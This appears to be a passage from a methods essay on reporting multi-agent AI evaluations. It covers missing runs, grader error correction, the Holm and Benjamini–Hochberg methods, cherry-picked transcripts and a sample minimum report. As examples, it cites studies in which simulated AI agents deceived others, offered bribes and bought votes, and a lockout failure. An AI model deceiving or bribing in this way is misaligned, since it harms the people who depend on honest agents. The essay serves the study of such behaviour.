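Evaluators can account for missing runs by publishing the number of runs started, finished and excluded, with reasons, and by calculating the result under the least and most favourable treatment of the missing runs. If 12 queue runs start, 10 finish and 2 of those 10 collapse, the collapse rate among all 12 is between 2/12 (17%) and 4/12 (33%), before allowing for sampling error. If a conclusion holds at both ends of that range, the missing runs don't affect it.

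Compared systems should also be treated the same way. When an improved check of the Opus 4.6 results found more leaked answers on BrowseComp, Anthropic removed the leaks and reran 11 questions for the multi-agent system, which still answered 8 of them correctly. For the single agent, it marked all 3 newly found cases as wrong without rerunning them. The corrected scores are 86.57% for the multi-agent system and 83.73% for the single agent, a gap of 2.8 points. Because Anthropic disclosed both procedures, readers can calculate that marking all 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have reduced the gap to about 2.2 points.

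Grading rules can have larger effects than exclusions. When Masters and colleagues regraded fixed outputs, the largest shift was 20.9 points, on MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions. The same submissions pass 34.2% of the time if passing means beating the median competitor, and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. That gap is not very alarming, since a gold medal is a higher standard. Their result for τ-bench, a test of tool use, is more troubling because it compares two types of grader that are both meant to measure success. One checks the final state of a database and the other checks the agent's tool calls. The choice between them moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On simpler tests, such as short programming problems, alternative rules moved scores by 1 point or less.

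Evaluators can fix the rule before the runs, publish results under any reasonable alternative, and check a sample of the grader's decisions by hand. Akkil and colleagues did such a check when they used a language model to search their towns for deception. The simulation's records supported only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of the 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the rejected flags concerned agents that had truthfully reported a theft or arson.

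If a hand-checked sample shows that the grader flags a share a of real cases and a share b of all other transcripts, and it flags a share f overall, the corrected rate is

(f − b) / (a − b).

If a grader flags 20% of transcripts, catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the estimated true rate is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%. The interval around this estimate should also allow for uncertainty in the 90% and 10% figures.

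Many comparisons create a different problem. Comparing six models in pairs on each of the four endings of the conflict experiment takes 60 tests. The Bonferroni correction from the section on run counts limits the false alarms among them but sacrifices power. Two alternatives sacrifice less:

- *Holm's method* sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni against even one false alarm.
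- The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the k smallest. For independent tests, it keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results at 5% or less.

For p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, two results are significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. These methods work only if m, the number of comparisons, includes every comparison the evaluator tried, not just those reported in the paper.

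Finally, evaluators are usually tempted to publish the most striking run as an example. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of a thousand has a 51% chance of appearing at least once in the 720 runs of the conflict experiment. Readers who see that transcript without a count of how often the behaviour occurred may think it is typical. For example, Anthropic reports the job-queue run with 2.4 million requests but gives no figures for the other runs. Even a "representative" run, like those shown for the five towns, is chosen after seeing the results. Drawing the example at random avoids this problem. An evaluator who also wants to show an extreme run can give its rank, such as the worst of 120.

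Masters and colleagues propose publishing a *rollout card* with each result. It contains the full record of every run, the rule used to score them, and a list of what that rule left out. Others can then apply a different rule to the same runs. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prevent selective reporting, because evaluators can still choose which metrics and runs to release. Publishing a plan before the first run makes such choices easier to detect.

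### A minimum report

The next table is a complete minimum report for the ten invented runs of the job queue with five copies of model A. It adds a lost run to show how to handle one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantities | Collapse rate and average number of finished jobs for this configuration |
| Configuration | Five copies of model A (March version), standard prompt, 50 rounds, at most ten jobs a round |
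| Runs | 10 planned, 11 started, 10 finished; a new seed for each |
| Failed runs | A power cut stopped one run in round 3; the evaluator replaced it under a rule written beforehand |
| Grading | A program counts finished jobs; five rounds in a row without one count as a collapse |
| Collapse rate | 2 of 10, or 20% (Wilson interval 6% to 51%); 3 of 11 if the lost run counts as a collapse |
| Finished jobs | Average 350 (t interval 267 to 433); 404 in the eight runs without a collapse (381 to 426) |
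| All results | 410, 380, 430, 120, 400, 420, 390, 150, 440, 360 |
| Comparisons tried | None |
| Changes after seeing results | None |
| Transcripts shown | Run 7 (390 jobs), drawn at random; run 4 (120 jobs), the worst of ten |
| Not covered | Other models, agent mixes, prompts, loads and scenarios |
| Records | All transcripts, seeds and the grading program are public |

These entries support the claim that the queue can collapse with five copies of model A. They don't show whether collapses are rare or common, since the interval runs from 6% to 51%. In a study of several configurations, the evaluator would also report how many there were, how they were chosen, and the weight of each in any average. If the outcome is a score for each agent, the evaluator also has to treat each run as one cluster when computing the intervals.

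### Whether existence proofs need intervals

Researchers could object that much of this is unsuited to exploratory work. Showing that agents can do something takes only one success, and an interval around that success adds nothing. Long runs are also expensive, so requiring 100 repeats might prevent the most interesting experiments.

The first part of the objection is right. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports the 30 hours. If the computer accepts the proof, the agents have shown that they can do it, and repeating the project would hardly strengthen that conclusion. The same holds for a safety failure, such as a single lockout in the conflict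 experiment.

An existence proof still has to establish that the event occurred. In the town of Grok agents, Akkil and colleagues found about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. When they checked the records of all five towns, they could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. Citing one of those conversations as proof of successful bribery would have been an error, and reporting an interval would not have corrected it.

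The number of attempts also matters. A success on the first attempt and a success after 200 failures both show that something is possible, but they have very different implications for anyone who wants to rely on it or guard against it. Business Today's account also describes more than 1,000 agents building a prototype operating system in eight days, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. Reporting that number, or replacing "several" with a figure, requires no extra runs, so the cost of repeats doesn't justify omitting either.

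The objection fails once a paper says "often", "tends to" or "more than" instead of "can", because these are claims about frequency, even in a paper that calls itself exploratory. An exploratory paper can avoid them by describing what happened in each run and leaving the frequency to a later study with new runs.
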